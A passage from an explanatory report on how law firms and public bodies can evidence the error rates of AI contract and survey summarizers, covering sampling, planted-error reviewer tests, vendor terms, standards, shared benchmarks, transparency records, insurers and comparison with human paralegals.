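Reviewers who catch only 80% of errors have about a 4% chance of finding all 14 planted ones. But the planted errors must resemble the tool's own. If the firm plants wrong dates but the tool mostly omits whole clauses, the test will overstate the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch. The main claim depends heavily on that share, because reviewers who catch only half of 40 errors leave 20, twice the limit. Reviewers need a method that can find omissions, such as searching every contract for "terminate", "cancel" and "change of control".

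Retesting keeps the earlier evidence valid, but it does not reduce the number of errors. The firm shouldn't count later corrections toward its limit of ten, because the client may not learn of a termination right until after it has paid for the company.

Discovering that the lawyers had sampled only typed contracts would be an undercutting defeater. The error rate might still be below 2%, but the sample would no longer be enough to show that. If an associate found 60 wrong summaries, that would rebut the subclaim itself.

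Gathering the evidence in this example takes about 175 hours, far less than the 1,000 it would take to read all 2,000 contracts. Reading the 149 contracts takes about 75 hours, and searching each of the 2,000 for three minutes takes another 100.

### What vendors publish and promise

The firm can collect much of this evidence itself, but outside help with the error rate and changes to the tool would be useful. Several kinds of organization could provide some of that help, though none appears to have set a numerical limit on errors in legal summaries.

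Vendors probably know the most about their tools' mistakes. According to Alexander, evaluators in Thomson Reuters' CoCoBench tests distinguish properly supported claims from those with no citation, faulty reasoning, an invented authority or the wrong source. The company could presumably report how often each kind of error occurs, but Alexander gives no such figures.

A vendor's accuracy figure may also depend on the questions the vendor chose. Thomson Reuters reported that its AI-Assisted Research tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers used it (Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024)). Magesh and colleagues found that the same tool answered 42% of their questions accurately. Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues included questions meant to mislead and did not count incomplete answers as accurate. A firm could not learn from either figure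 how well the tool summarizes supply contracts.

Vendors promise very little about accuracy in their standard contracts. Customers who accept Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) acknowledge that output "may contain errors and misstatements or may be incomplete". But Harvey warrants that its service will conform in all material respects to its specifications. This warranty would be valuable if the specifications included an error rate for summaries. Without one, a customer would struggle to show that leaving one termination right out of a summary breached the warranty.

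LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), which cover AI features that create summaries, make users responsible for verifying the information and exclude liability for errors or omissions. LexisNexis may also change how its services work without notice, so a firm could not rely on these terms to learn when to retest. The contract-review company Luminance provides its product with "no assurance of accuracy or completeness", according to its *AI and Legal Disclaimer*. Such wording is common among AI providers generally. *The Roadmap episode 29* (2025), a survey of their terms by the law firm Bristows, quotes one provider that rules out any reliance on its models without independent verification.

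Harvey caps its liability for most claims at $250,000 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is greater, and excludes lost profits. LexisNexis caps its liability at the customer's direct damages or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. If a missed termination right cost the buyer $2 million, the firm could recover little of that from the vendor under these terms. A large firm may be able to negotiate better ones.

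Some vendors also require human review. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits customers from using its AI to help provide legal advice unless a qualified professional reviews the output first. Harvey's *Acceptable Use Policy* likewise forbids giving legal advice without human review. These rules provide no evidence of how many errors the reviewer will catch.

Vendors can reasonably defend their disclaimers, because whether an error is material depends on the decision the client has to make, which the vendor usually doesn't know. A vendor could still promise a result on a defined task, such as finding at least 98% of the termination clauses in a published set of supply contracts. A firm could then check how closely its own contracts resemble that set.

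### Management standards

Some vendors and law firms advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses mainly on an organization's practices and processes, whereas the EU AI Act targets individual systems. DNV, which issues certificates, also describes the standard on its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* page as a way to establish "structured process governance".

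A certified vendor is more likely to record changes and follow up on complaints, which supports the subclaims about retesting and correction. But the certificate doesn't show whether the vendor's tool omits one termination right in 20 or one in 2,000.

A companion standard sets rules for certifiers on how to plan audits, how long audits take and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate (iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). The UK's national accreditation body has also begun to accredit certifiers, starting with the British Standards Institution (BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*). The accreditor checks the certifier and the certifier checks the vendor's processes, but neither has to check a summary against the contract it summarizes.

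The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts more emphasis on measurement. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. However, the framework is voluntary, and each organization decides how much risk to tolerate.

Williams argues that legal institutions use processes like these in place of evidence they do not have. The New York court system, for example, approves AI tools for its judges and staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for a particular task. A committee of the state bar has advised legal aid organizations, which have little money or technical expertise, to track their own error rates.

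### Benchmarks run by law firms

Law firms could obtain much stronger evidence by pooling their tests. If ten firms each checked summaries of 150 supply contracts and found no material errors, they could use the combined sample of 1,500 to rule out an error rate of 0.2% or more. They would have to use the same version of the tool, the same prompt and the same marking rule on similar contracts. They could keep the contracts confidential by sharing only the counts. Williams notes that law firms currently don't record or share their pilots.

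Some law firms work together on testing. Reed Smith, Fisher Phillips, McDermott Will & Emery and Ogletree Deakins belonged to the consortium behind the Vals AI study (Ambrogi 2025, *Vals AI Issues Open Call for Vendors*). Any vendor that withdrew its results had to do so publicly (Legal IT Insider, *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*). Bird & Bird says that it and four other firms are working with the Swiss technology company Logol on an index of how well AI models perform in different areas of law.

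In Britain, the Legal IT Innovators Group (Litig) launched an AI Transparency Charter in October 2025. Signatories commit to backing their accuracy claims with test data and disclosing where their AI should not be relied on. Vendors are asked to describe their tools, data and testing methods on a standard form. Litig hopes they will publish the completed forms, or at least show them to prospective customers (Legal IT Insider's *Litig unveils AI Transparency Charter*). Harvey signed in December 2025, according to Litig.

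A firm could use the charter to request the evidence for its second subclaim. But the charter is voluntary, and Litig has no resources to monitor or audit compliance. Litig's *Glossary of Terms* defines accuracy as the proportion of correct and relevant results among all tests, but sets no minimum. It advises people who report accuracy to explain how they determined it.

Benchmarks can also give misleading reassurance. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *There's No Free Benchmark* that law needs public benchmarks because outsiders know so little about commercial tools, but they warn that interested parties can capture or weaken a benchmark. *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that some legal benchmarks mark answers against written criteria, while others ask experts which of two answers is better. Only the first method can produce an error rate.

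### The UK's algorithmic transparency records

With a few exemptions, the UK government requires central government bodies to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with citizens or significantly influences decisions about people. These records could show the public what evidence a department has for its summaries.

In July 2026, Ofsted, which inspects schools and colleges in England, published the record for its *Survey Summarisation Tool*. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to summarize comments from parents and learners and flag safeguarding concerns. Ofsted first had ten inspectors try it on 800 invented comments. Data scientists then tested its accuracy on six real surveys, and inspectors tried it on 12. A further study used six sets of real comments that Ofsted had combined to reach a suitable size.

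Ofsted recognizes that the tool may fail to highlight a significant comment and that an inspector may then give it less weight. Its main safeguard is that an inspector will still read every response. In the next tests, planned for 20 to 30 live inspections, a quality assurance inspector would read the responses before opening the tool, and the lead inspector would not see the output at all. This is a good design because the tool can't influence either inspector's first reading.

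The record therefore contains much of an assurance case, including the intended use, a serious risk and a safeguard. It lacks an error rate from the completed tests and a limit the tool must meet before Ofsted adopts it. The safeguard removes much of the need for a strict limit, provided inspectors keep reading every response after the pilot ends.

The Department for Business and Trade's record *Business Growth Service AI Summariser* covers a tool that recommends official guidance to businesses. The department plans for analysts to review the tool's output every month. These reviews could reveal a decline after a change to the model, but only if the analysts use the same marking rule each time.

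Open Rights Group has criticized the lack of records for the Home Office's asylum tools, but the wording of the requirement may allow this omission. A department that regards a summary as a reading aid could argue that the summary does not significantly influence the decision, even though an error in it might.

### Insurers and auditors

Professional insurers have a financial reason to ask for evidence. Law firms in England and Wales must carry indemnity insurance on minimum terms set by the SRA. Those terms cover civil liability for legal work in general, which should include negligent advice based on a faulty AI summary. An insurer could ask a firm how it tests its tools and charge more if the testing is poor. No insurer appears to have published a maximum error rate that firms must meet.

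Insurers' claims records would also be slow to reveal a problem. They include an error only if someone notices it, loses money and makes a claim, which may take years. Harvey promises its customers that it will maintain "industry-standard insurance" from insurers that meet a minimum financial rating. This makes it more likely that an insurer could pay a valid claim against Harvey, but it is not evidence of the summaries' quality.

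An independent auditor could provide most of the missing evidence for the supply contracts by marking the sample again, planting errors for the reviewers to find and checking the log of changes. It would need access to confidential contracts and would need lawyers who understand them. *Mind the Gap* describes the standards for AI audits and the criteria for accrediting outside auditors as still evolving, so a client would struggle to judge whether an auditor was competent.

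In safety engineering, a certification authority accepts an assurance case only if it finds no major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence. No such authority exists for contract summaries, so the client would have to examine the case or pay someone else to do it. Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers of assurance cases. The models found some real problems, but they invented others and gave vague advice, so people still had to refine the reviews.

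### Whether human practice is the fair comparison

Law firms have relied on paralegals' summaries for decades without asking anyone to certify an error rate. A limit of 0.5% may therefore hold a model to a higher standard than people have been shown to meet. The lawyers in the Vals AI test included only about half the required facts, and the law students who reviewed debt claims without AI missed about a quarter of the defects. If a firm rejects a tool for exceeding the limit and goes back to people who make more mistakes, its clients are worse off.

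Without a language model, some people would have no summary at all. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. A tenant without a lawyer may be better off with an imperfect summary of a lease than with 60 pages they cannot understand.

An assurance case can use this comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments as a recognized type. The firm could replace its limit of ten errors with the claim that the tool's summaries contain no more material errors than its paralegals' summaries of the same contracts. It would no longer need to agree on an acceptable rate with the client, but it would have to measure two error rates instead of one. Such comparisons are scarce in law. When the general counsel of a legal services organization told a New York hearing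 what the profession needed to find out about AI, he had to draw on data from medicine.

Comparing averages also ignores how the errors are distributed. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 contracts give the supplier a termination right through an unusual definition of "change of control". Twenty paralegals each summarize 100 contracts, including five of these, and each paralegal has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the definition. On average, one paralegal misunderstands it and misses five rights. A model that has the same 5% chance and treats every contract the same way also misses five on average. But the paralegals together would almost never miss more than 50 of the rights, while the model has a 5% chance of missing all 100.

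A shared model can also weaken checks that used to be independent. Harvey and Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) both warn customers that other users may receive similar or identical output. If the buyer's lawyers and the bank's lawyers use the same tool, both may miss the same right. Governments face a similar risk. *LLMs In The Public Sector*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, gives the example of a summarizer that favors comments about convenience over those about environmental risks. If several departments used it, their consultation summaries would all have the same bias.

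People repeat one another's mistakes too, since they learn from the same checklists and colleagues. In *Edward Wong*, solicitors across Hong Kong followed the same risky practice. A model's repeated error may be easier to correct. A random sample of 149 would almost certainly include some of the 100 contracts in the example, and once the firm finds the error in one, it can search for the definition and summarize all the affected contracts again.

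The sample is much less likely to catch a rare error. If only ten of the 2,000 contracts used the unusual definition, the sample would have about a 46% chance of including none of them. The firm could pass its test and miss all ten rights. Fifty firms with similar collections could together miss 500, and many of them would have no sign of the error. The vendor is in the best position to notice, because a complaint from one customer could prompt it to look for the same error elsewhere and warn the others.
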